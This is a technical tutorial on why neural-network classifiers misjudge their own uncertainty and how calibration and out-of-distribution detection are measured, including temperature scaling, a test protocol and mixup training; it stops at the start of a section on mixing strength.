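# Training neural networks on mixed, adversarial and out-of-distribution data to improve their uncertainty estimates

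## Why networks trained on clean data misjudge their own uncertainty

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes and gives a probability for its choice, which people and other software then act on. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about whether something is in the way, and a health-care system that should pass doubtful diagnoses to a doctor. Neither works if the network reports 99% confidence in predictions that are right only 80% of the time. Networks trained in the ordinary way are often overconfident like this, partly because of their training examples. Researchers have therefore tried blending the examples with one another, perturbing them, or adding pictures that don't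 belong to the task.

One classifier serves as the example throughout. It recognises ten classes, including cat, dog, truck and ship, and it receives three pictures: a clear photograph of a cat, the same photograph blurred, and a photograph of a circuit board.

### From logits to confidence

The final layer of the network produces ten real numbers, one for each class, known as logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

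$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} \exp(z_j)}.$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that largest probability is the network's confidence. Since the ten probabilities sum to one, confidence can never fall below 10%, and a picture that belongs to none of the ten classes still receives one of the ten names. Only the differences between logits matter. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) writes the confidence as

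$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \hat{y}} \exp(-\Delta_j)},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $\Delta_j$ is the gap between its logit and the logit of class $j$. Widening any of the gaps raises the confidence.

Each training picture has a label, usually a one-hot vector. With ten classes, the label for a cat picture is ten numbers, with a 1 for cat and a 0 for every other class. The training loss is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_k y_k \log p_k$, where $y_k$ is the label's entry for class $k$ and $p_k$ is the network's predicted probability for that class. For the cat picture, this reduces to $-\log p_{\text{cat}}$, so the loss depends only on the probability of the labelled class. Training on clean data means adjusting the network's weights to minimise the average loss over unaltered pictures with one-hot labels. Many papers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

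### Cross-entropy and the pull towards certainty

Suppose the network ranks cat first for the clear photograph, and the other nine logits all lie the same distance below. The formulas above then give these values:

| Gap between cat and every other class | Confidence in cat | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.1% | 0.797 |
| 4 | 85.9% | 0.153 |
| 6 | 97.8% | 0.022 |
| 8 | 99.7% | 0.0030 |
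| 10 | 99.96% | 0.0004 |

The prediction is correct in every row, so widening the gap after the first row cannot improve accuracy on this picture. Each widening still lowers the loss, though no finite gap brings it to zero. The gradient, which equals the softmax output minus the label, behaves the same way. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* that with a one-hot label, the gradient can approach zero only as the true class's logit rises ever further above the others.

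Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier drives the loss towards zero while the weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. The direction of the weights settles, and so do the predicted classes, but the growing weights keep making the predictions more confident. The proof covers deep networks only in a restricted setting, so the evidence for them is mostly experimental.

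Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, tracked a 50-layer network through 350 training passes over CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After the 150th pass, when the learning rate dropped, the average loss on test pictures began to rise. The whole increase came from misclassified pictures, while the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling. The predicted distributions became sharper for both groups, so the network was growing more confident in its wrong answers. Accuracy can improve in the meantime. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, and saw test error fall from 29% to 27% while the test loss was rising.

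A network that fits every training label and goes on training approaches 100% confidence on nearly everything, right or wrong, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy approaches its error rate. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, observed this in a small image network trained on 10,000 synthetic pictures of cars and trucks. Early in training, when test error was still above 20%, confidence matched accuracy well. By the end, miscalibration was close to the test error on test pictures and close to zero on training pictures. A comparison network that received new pictures throughout, and so had no fixed set to memorise, stayed well calibrated.

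*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference in calibration between training and test data through the margin, the amount by which the true class's logit exceeds the highest logit among the other classes. Cross-entropy pushes margins up only on training examples, and every misclassified test example has a negative margin by definition. In the paper's experiments on a small network, the optimiser Muon produced unusually large training margins, almost no calibration error on the training set, and severe overconfidence on the test set.

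It is less clear how much the size of modern networks contributes to their overconfidence. Guo and colleagues found that miscalibration grew with depth and width, and also when they weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) cites a wide network with an average confidence of 87% but an accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-100. But its simulations show that plain logistic regression is overconfident too, so shrinking the network would not completely fix the problem.

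One-hot labels may also contribute to overconfidence. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Mixup Training* that a one-hot label leaves no room for uncertainty about the picture, so the network is in a sense trained to be overconfident. A soft label instead spreads its probability over several classes. The simplest way to make one is label smoothing. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) replace the one-hot label $y$ with $(1-\lambda)y + \lambda/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, the target for a picture of a cat becomes 91% cat and 1% for each other class. The loss is then lowest when the cat logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln 91$, or about 4.5, and widening the gap further increases the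 loss.

Networks tend to be overconfident, but there are exceptions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found no general trend for newer or more accurate image networks to be worse calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet, an image collection with a thousand classes, because their accuracy exceeded their confidence. One of them, ConvNeXt, reached 86.2% accuracy with an average gap of 9.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its gap was only 3.8 points.

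The newer networks used extensive pretraining, heavier data augmentation and stronger regularisation, and Hekler and colleagues did not separate their effects. These networks were not trained on clean data in the strict sense, so the finding is compatible with the mechanism above. But it means that anyone judging a network has to measure whether it is overconfident or underconfident.

### Ambiguous pictures and missing knowledge

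A network might be unsure about a cat for two reasons. The photograph may be so blurred that it could equally show a small dog. This is data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, and more training pictures of the same kind will not remove it. Or the training data may have included too few cats, no hairless breeds or, in the case of the circuit board, nothing relevant at all. This is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) distinguishes the two by noting that if the true probability of each class given the picture were known exactly, no epistemic uncertainty would remain, even if several classes were still possible.

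Whether uncertainty counts as reducible or irreducible depends on how someone has set up the problem. For example, a second, sharper photograph would remove uncertainty that was irreducible with only the first. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which is treated as chance until somebody measures the coin's physical state.

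Model uncertainty is also not quite the same as the uncertainty that more data removes, because the kind of data matters. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the answer depends on a single unknown bit. No amount of data from the deployment distribution reveals the bit, but one observation obtained another way does. The circuit board example is similar. A million more photographs from the ten classes would contain no information about circuit boards, but a modest number of pictures from outside those classes might help.

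A single softmax output does not distinguish ambiguity in the input from gaps in the network's training. If a network assigns 60% probability to "cat", the picture may be ambiguous, or the network may have been poorly trained on similar pictures.

One-hot labels worsen the problem by discarding ambiguity that people can see. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected an average of about 51 human judgments for each test picture in CIFAR-10. Classifiers of the time did not reproduce the human pattern of doubt, but training on the full distributions of human labels corrected this.

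*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) used the same judgments to examine temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's confidence with one number. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, fitting that number to human label distributions softened the network's confidence more than fitting it to single labels did. The factor was about 1.3 for image networks and between 2.2 and 3.5 for language networks judging whether one sentence follows from another, though some of the language networks were right only about half the time. The resulting loss in quality was small for the image networks.

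### Familiar, shifted and out-of-distribution inputs

The clear cat is a familiar input because it comes from the same distribution as the training data. The blurred cat is an example of covariate shift, a change in how inputs look that doesn't change the correct label. The circuit board is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which belongs to none of the classes the network learned. Some papers also apply "OOD" to shifted inputs. The distinction matters because a hospital that buys a new mammography scanner has shifted data, and its classifier still has to give answers. Roschewitz and colleagues test on such shifts and distinguish them from unrelated pictures, such as photographs of textures.

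For the clear picture of a cat, the network's confidence should match its accuracy on such pictures. It should still classify the blurred cat as a cat, but its confidence should fall by as much as blur lowers its accuracy. For the circuit board, the best available output is close to 10% for every class.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes shifts that keep the link between input and answer valid from changes that reduce the information the input contains about the answer. Heavy blur is a change of the second kind. If it has wiped out an animal's ears and whiskers, even a perfect model should be unsure what the animal is.

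Training on clean data doesn't directly teach a network how to respond to the circuit board, because the loss includes no examples like it. Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of a network trained only on cats and dogs that receives an image of a bird. The bird's features match the cat class poorly, but they may match the dog class even less. Softmax compares the classes only with each other, so it tends to assign most of the probability to cat. In one common family of networks, confidence can even rise as inputs move further from the training data.

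Networks also misjudge their uncertainty when inputs differ from the training data. A small network trained on upright handwritten digits gave confident wrong answers for some rotated ones, mistaking a 3 for an 8. Hekler and colleagues found that such shifts generally raise confidence relative to accuracy. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the average gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points for older networks. It narrowed by 2.2 to 3.7 points for newer networks, because the shift partly offset their initial underconfidence.

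### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, a calibrated classifier gets 80 right. One that gets 65 right is overconfident, and one that gets 95 right is underconfident. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so a single prediction can't show whether a classifier is calibrated.

A classifier can be well calibrated but useless. Suppose a test set contains ten classes in equal numbers, and the classifier answers "cat" with 10% confidence every time. It is right one time in ten, which matches its confidence. In practice, it is more common for a classifier to be accurate but poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was more accurate on CIFAR-100 than a five-layer network of an older design, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while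 the older network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched.

Confidence scores should also rank right answers above wrong ones. Someone who wants to send doubtful pictures to a human reviewer needs this ranking, whatever the actual figures. A classifier that gives 99% to all its right answers and 97% to all its wrong ones ranks them perfectly, though its confidence in the wrong answers is far too high. Gawlikowski and colleagues describe a two-class network that can be calibrated but still cannot rank its answers. It assigns every test input to class A with probability 1, although half the inputs belong to class B. A correction after training can lower every confidence to 50%, which makes the network calibrated, but no threshold can pick out the errors because all inputs still have the same confidence.

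No answer is correct for the circuit board, so we can assess little besides ranking, which here means whether the network assigns it lower confidence than it assigns familiar pictures. A change to the training data can improve results on one of these counts and worsen them on another.

### Three ways to alter the training data

Mixup takes a weighted average of two training images and averages their labels with the same weights. For example, a blend of 70% cat and 30% truck gets the soft label 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck.

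For each image, adversarial training searches for the change to the pixels that most increases the current network's loss, within a fixed limit on the size of the change. The network then trains on the altered image with its original label, so an altered picture of a cat is still labelled "cat".

Outlier exposure keeps the original training pictures and their labels unchanged and adds pictures from outside the ten classes. The loss on these added pictures is lowest when the network's prediction is uncertain, typically 10% for each class. The network therefore sees direct examples of inputs that should get low confidence, which blended or perturbed pictures of cats don't provide.

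Most of these methods still use a good deal of clean data, so calling them alternatives to it is a little misleading. Outlier exposure always trains on the ordinary labelled pictures alongside the extra ones. Some versions of adversarial training replace every picture with a perturbed one, while others keep some clean pictures in each batch. Mixup draws its blending weights from a Beta(alpha, alpha) distribution, where alpha sets the mixing strength, and Thulasidasan and colleagues note that setting alpha to zero recovers clean-data training. At an alpha of 0.2, a common choice, about two thirds of the blends consist of at least 90% of one picture, so the network often sees a nearly clean picture with a nearly one-hot label.

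## Measuring uncertainty and setting a clean-data baseline

To tell whether mixup, adversarial training or outlier exposure has improved a network's uncertainty estimates, developers need a measure that suits the decision the estimates will inform, and a well-tuned network trained on clean data for comparison. Some measures ignore accuracy, so a useless network can score well on them. A new method may also beat the clean-trained network only because nobody applied a correction to that network that takes a fraction of a second to compute.

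| What the network's output is for | Measure | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Using the probabilities themselves, for instance to weigh costs | Negative log-likelihood, Brier score, expected calibration error | Lower |
| Turning away inputs from outside the known classes | AUROC | Higher |
| Turning them away while accepting nearly all familiar inputs | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Lower |
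| Answering some inputs and passing the rest to a person | Risk-coverage curve | Lower risk at the same coverage |

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. To compute it, sort $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins by their confidence. For each bin $B_m$, find the share of right answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

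$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first bin contains 60 predictions, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85. The second contains 40, with an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.60. The expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$, or 8%.

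The absolute value hides the direction of the error. If the 40 less confident predictions had an accuracy of 0.70, the network would be underconfident on them, but the ECE would still be 0.08. *LiST* (2026) describes a signed version that drops the absolute value, so that positive values mean overconfidence and negative ones underconfidence. In this example, the signed version would be 0.04. A reliability diagram shows the direction for each bin by plotting accuracy against confidence.

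Binning can make ECE too high or too low. It can make ECE too low because errors inside a bin can cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. For example, suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.91 and accuracy 0.99, and the other half have confidence 0.99 and accuracy 0.91. Each half is off by 0.08, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so it adds nothing to the ECE.

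Chance, on the other hand, tends to push the estimate up. If a perfectly calibrated network makes 25 predictions at 80% confidence, it usually won't get exactly 20 right, and the expected gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.06. With 2,500 predictions, it is about 0.006. Because ECE takes absolute values, these chance gaps don't cancel across bins. Using more bins means fewer calibration errors cancel within a bin, but each bin also holds fewer predictions, so chance matters more.

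Papers can therefore seem to contradict each other about the direction of ECE's bias. Dogah reports the Brier score alongside ECE on the grounds that ECE tends to understate miscalibration, while Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, write that ECE tends to overstate it. Either can happen, depending on the bins and the size of the test set. The upward bias is also smaller for more accurate networks, which makes comparisons between networks unreliable. For one family of image networks in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, ECE rose with classification error under one number of bins and fell under another.

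*Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of the language model GPT-5.2 on the multiple-choice test MMLU differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins. The model's stated confidence was almost always one of a few round values such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a bin boundary slightly put many answers in a different bin.

How the bins are drawn can matter even more than how many there are. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a rival method called IB-EDL lowered a language model's ECE on science questions from 6.4% to 2.3% when the bins had equal width, but only from 6.1% to 5.9% when each bin held the same number of predictions.

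Calibration error can also be estimated without bins. Berta, Braun and colleagues use part of the test data to fit a function that corrects the network's probabilities, then measure how much the correction helps on the rest. If the best correction helps little, there was little miscalibration to remove. In expectation, the estimate never exceeds the true calibration error, so any bias is downward. However, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator of the squared calibration error is guaranteed to approach the true value without assumptions about the data.

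### Scores that also count accuracy

A constant predictor, such as the earlier one with 10% confidence in every answer, gets a perfect ECE if its output matches the overall class frequencies, as *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) observes. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score compare each prediction with the true label of that particular input, so they penalise such a predictor. For input $i$, let $p_{i,k}$ be the predicted probability of class $k$, let $y_i$ be the true class, and let $y_{i,k}$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Then

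$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i,y_i}, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{i,k}-y_{i,k})^2.$$

NLL is the cross-entropy from training, computed on test data. Compare the constant predictor with a network that gives 99% to its chosen class, spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other nine, and is right 95% of the time:

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
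|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 10% for every class | 10% | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% confident, 95% accurate | 95% | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

ECE prefers the constant predictor, and the other two scores strongly prefer the network that can recognise things.

Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting the true probabilities. They differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The NLL for an input is 4.6 when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.01, and 6.9 when it gives 0.001. It has no upper limit, so a few very confident errors can dominate the NLL of a whole test set. The Brier score for a single input can never exceed 2.

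*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that any proper score splits into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part that the best possible correction of the probabilities would remove. Refinement error is what remains because the predictions don't separate the classes well enough. The constant predictor's Brier score of 0.90 is all refinement error. If the 99% confident network's mistakes fall evenly on the other classes, about 0.002 of its 0.099 Brier score is calibration error and 0.097 is refinement error. An improvement in NLL or Brier score could come from either part, so accuracy and ECE are worth reporting as well.

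### Ranking unfamiliar inputs and deciding when to abstain

For unfamiliar inputs such as the circuit board, the test is whether the network's confidence $s$ is higher on familiar pictures $x_1,\dots,x_N$ than on OOD pictures $u_1,\dots,u_L$. AUROC is the share of pairs in which it is, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[s(x_i)>s(u_j)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s(x_i)=s(u_j)]\Bigr).$$

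If three cats get confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 and two circuit boards get 0.70 and 0.50, the cat has the higher confidence in five of the six cat-board pairs, so AUROC is 83%. Halving every confidence would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

A system in use needs one threshold, and AUROC averages over all of them. The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) looks at a single, strict one. Choose the threshold $t$ so that 95% of familiar pictures have confidence of at least $t$, and count the OOD pictures that get through:

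$$\text{FPR95} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[s(u_j)\ge t].$$

Some papers treat the OOD pictures as the positive class. Their FPR95 is the share of familiar pictures wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD ones. This can differ a good deal from the FPR95 computed with familiar pictures as the positive class, so a report should state which convention it uses.

A network can have a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR95. Xie and colleagues tested a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures on pictures from CIFAR-100 and got an AUROC of 87.4% but an FPR95 of 60.9%. They also found that better calibration doesn't guarantee better detection of unfamiliar pictures. For networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, four methods cut ECE from 5.5% to about 2% or less but lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 pictures from 85.0% to between 80.9% and 83.3%.

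The last decision in the table is whether to answer at all. Suppose the network answers only when its confidence $c_i$ is at least $t$ and passes everything else to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is its error rate on them:

$$\text{coverage}(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge t], \qquad \text{risk}(t)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i\ge t]\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i\ne y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i\ge t]}.$$

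Lowering $t$ traces out the risk-coverage curve. In the earlier example of 100 predictions, keeping only the 60 confident ones gives a coverage of 60% and a risk of 15%, and keeping all 100 raises the risk to 25%.

AUROC can also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but these scores are hard to compare between networks because each network makes different mistakes. A weaker network may make many errors that are easy to flag, and so reach a higher AUROC while still returning more wrong answers. The risk-coverage curve accounts for how many errors each network makes.

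Calibration does matter when someone uses costs to set the confidence threshold for answering. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as asking a person, the network should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. The 60 predictions at 0.95 confidence meet that threshold, but 15% of them are wrong, so answering costs on average 1.5 times as much as asking.

Even so, accuracy often matters more than small differences in calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared the cost of two networks in this setting. One had a classification error 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had the lower cost at every abstention rate up to 70%.

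### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the correction that any clean-trained network should get before a new training method claims to beat it. It divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

For three classes with logits (4, 1, 0), the top probability is 0.94 at $T=1$ and 0.74 at $T=2$. Higher temperatures move the prediction towards equal probabilities, and temperatures below 1 sharpen it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

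Fitting $T$ means choosing the value that gives the lowest NLL on labelled validation images that the network did not train on, while keeping the trained network frozen. Guo and colleagues note that this is a convex problem with one unknown, which a standard solver finishes in about ten steps. Some papers choose the temperature that minimises ECE instead, but the result then depends on the bins. A fitted value above 1 means that the network was overconfident on the validation data, and a value below 1 means that it was underconfident.

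Fitting a single temperature is often enough. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, it reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which replaces the temperature with a full linear transformation of the logits, raised ECE to 25.5%. With a hundred classes, it had about 10,000 parameters to fit on only 5,000 validation images. Methods of intermediate flexibility sometimes do better than temperature scaling. Hekler and colleagues found that two of them beat it on ImageNet, though it was among the most reliable methods on their four biomedical datasets. *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of such corrections, points out that they need only the network's predictions, so they also work on a network whose weights are secret.

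Temperature scaling can change how a network ranks inputs by confidence. For example, if one image has logits (1.8, 0, 0) and another has logits (10, 9, 0), their confidences are 0.75 and 0.73 at $T=1$ but 0.55 and 0.62 at $T=2$, so the order reverses. This cannot happen with only two classes, but with more, AUROC and the risk-coverage curve may change and need to be measured again after scaling.

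The correction also assumes that future inputs resemble the validation pictures. Hekler and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on ordinary ImageNet pictures increased the ECE of EVA, one of the newer pretrained image networks they tested, by 1.8 percentage points on strongly corrupted pictures and by 3.4 points at the strongest level of corruption. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), scaling also raised the calibration error of a Llama language model from 0.178 to 0.251 on questions outside the domain used for fitting, although it gave the best ECE for most models on questions within that domain.

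### How well clean-trained networks are calibrated

In 2017, Guo and colleagues typically found ECE values between 4% and 10%, and temperature scaling brought most of their image networks below about 2.5%. Later studies disagree about what drives the variation. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) lists one that attributes it to network size, another to the type of architecture, and a third to pretraining. In a fairly clean test of pretraining, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared versions of the same network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE on ImageNet was between 1.8% and 1.9% for all three.

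Xie and colleagues recently measured the results of ordinary cross-entropy training, averaged over three runs. The table compares these with the results of their own method. ViT-B/32 is an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and Llama3-8B is a language model fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions.

| Network and task | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, early anchor | ECE, early anchor |
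|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 3.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 76.8% | 9.2% | 77.7% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10 | 97.8% | 1.9% | 97.4% | 0.5% |
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-100 | 87.6% | 9.6% | 87.5% | 0.9% |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 81.3% | 17.2% | 80.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 93.4% | 6.4% | 93.9% | 2.2% |

Pretraining evidently doesn't prevent overconfidence after ordinary fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions with only 1,119 training examples, the language model Llama3-8B got 18.7% of answers wrong and had an ECE of 17.2%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 98.5%. Qwen3-8B got only 8.5% wrong, but its ECE of 8.1% was again nearly as large as its error rate.

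Much of this overconfidence appears late in training, as it did in the older image networks. Xie and colleagues tracked Llama3-8B during fine-tuning on SciQ and found that accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% while ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3%.

EUA-Cal is designed to preserve the network's uncertainty from early in training. It trains the network normally up to a chosen point, such as pass 60 of 200 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and stores a frozen copy. The main training then minimises the usual cross-entropy plus two penalties. The first grows as the network's predictions move away from those of the frozen copy. The second compares the predictions with a soft label based on how close the picture's features are to the average for each class, using the frozen copy's internal features. A frozen copy from late in training worked much less well, giving an ECE of 6.2% on CIFAR-100 compared with 1.3%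 for the early copy.

These are large improvements over the uncorrected network, but Xie and colleagues did not compare against temperature scaling. In the appendix to *On the Pitfall of Mixup Training for Uncertainty Calibration*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) report that their clean-trained ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.65% on CIFAR-10 and 2.35% on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling, using bins with equal numbers of predictions. EUA-Cal reached 0.50% and 1.18% with the same kind of bins. The comparison is rough because the training schedules and the number of bins differed, but it suggests that temperature scaling alone would achieve most of the gain on CIFAR-10, and that EUA-Cal may keep an advantage on CIFAR-100.

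EUA-Cal might still have a benefit that temperature scaling can't provide. In ordinary training, the network's confidence on pictures it initially classified with low confidence rises until it nearly matches its confidence on easy ones. Temperature scaling can't restore this difference because it divides all logits by the same number. EUA-Cal raised AUROC on OOD pictures by 1.3 percentage points on average, a small effect that is consistent with this explanation.

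Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. They advise choosing the training pass with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, and using the temperature to correct calibration. They found that calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different times in training, so the pass with the lowest validation loss before scaling is a compromise between them. Their method gave lower test loss across several kinds of network and data. It also takes very little extra computation, which makes it a sensible way to choose the clean-data baseline.

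Scaling can change the ranking of networks that start out underconfident. In ImageNet tests by Hekler and colleagues, it reversed the order of ConvNeXt and the older vision transformer by lowering ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6%, below the transformer's 2.1%. When they fine-tuned pretrained networks on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans, the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers, regardless of generation. A baseline measured on ImageNet is therefore a poor substitute for one measured on the task itself.

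### A test protocol

The following steps make a comparison between clean-data training and an altered training set reasonably fair.

1. Divide the labelled data into training, validation and test sets. Both Xie and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use 45,000, 5,000 and 10,000 pictures for CIFAR-10. Choose all settings, the stopping point and the temperature on the validation set, and keep the test set for the final measurement. If the test includes blurred or noisy copies of pictures, leave out those whose originals helped to fit the temperature.

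2. Train every method with several random seeds, and report the average and the spread. Gawlikowski and colleagues explain that random starting weights and the random order of the data lead to different networks, sometimes with noticeably different performance. Three seeds are common but may be too few. One method in the Llama3-8B experiments on ARC-Challenge had an average ECE of 12.2% with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so a single run could have made it look excellent or useless.

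3. Give each method the same tuning budget, including clean-data training. Its learning rate, weight decay and training length all affect calibration, and Guo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay went on improving calibration well after accuracy had peaked. Xie and colleagues ran most rival methods at one fixed setting, for example mixup with an alpha of 0.2, but chose the penalty weights for their own method from a range. A comparison like that favours the new method.

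4. Report accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE before and after temperature scaling, fitting a separate temperature for every trained network. Give the fitted temperatures and the number and type of bins. Scaling can reverse rankings, as it did for ConvNeXt and as it can for mixup. Compute AUROC, FPR95 and the risk-coverage curve both ways too.

5. Test covariate shift and OOD inputs separately. Accuracy, NLL and ECE apply only to the shifted pictures. Keep the temperature from the ordinary validation set, because a developer will seldom have labelled examples of the shift in advance.

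6. Choose OOD test pictures that share neither images nor classes with any outliers used in training. Otherwise the test shows only that the network remembers what it was taught to doubt. Tune the outlier method on a third set of OOD pictures, or on none. Check for overlap with the familiar classes as well: Tiny-ImageNet includes Egyptian cats and golden retrievers, so a CIFAR-10 network that confidently calls them "cat" and "dog" is right, but a careless OOD test would count both answers as failures.

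## Training with mixup and choosing its strength

Mixup needs no extra images and hardly any extra computation, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it typically raises accuracy by one to three percentage points. Its effect on calibration is less predictable. Mixup lowers a network's confidence, which improves calibration if the network trained on clean data was overconfident and worsens it if not. The mixing strength, alpha, controls how far the confidence falls.

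### One batch of mixup

The method comes from *mixup* (2017). For a batch of pictures with one-hot labels, a training step works as follows.

1. Draw a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 from the Beta(alpha, alpha) distribution.
2. Shuffle a copy of the batch, so that each picture $x_i$ gets a random partner $x_j$.
3. Blend the pictures and their labels with the same weight:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

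4. Run the network on the blended pictures, compute the cross-entropy against the blended labels, and update the network as usual.

Take the earlier blend of 70% cat and 30% truck, where $\lambda$ is 0.7. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the truck picture becomes 170, and the result looks like a double exposure with a faint truck showing through the cat. With the matching soft label, the loss is $-0.7\log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3\log p_{\text{truck}}$. Three possible predictions give these losses:

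| Cat | Truck | Other eight classes together | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.40 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.84 |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.61 |

The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the label, which is 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck. The cat logit then exceeds the truck logit by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, and widening that gap raises the loss. The other eight classes still have a target of zero, so training can keep lowering their logits, which label smoothing would prevent.

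If the ten classes are equally common, about one pair in ten has two pictures from the same class, so its mixed label stays one-hot.

At test time, the network receives unblended pictures. If it could infer the blending weight perfectly from a picture, it would assign nearly 100% confidence to these and lower confidence only to blends. Real networks infer the weight imperfectly, and their outputs change gradually between a blend and an unblended picture. This is probably why training on blends also somewhat lowers their confidence on unblended pictures.

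### Mixing strength and collisions

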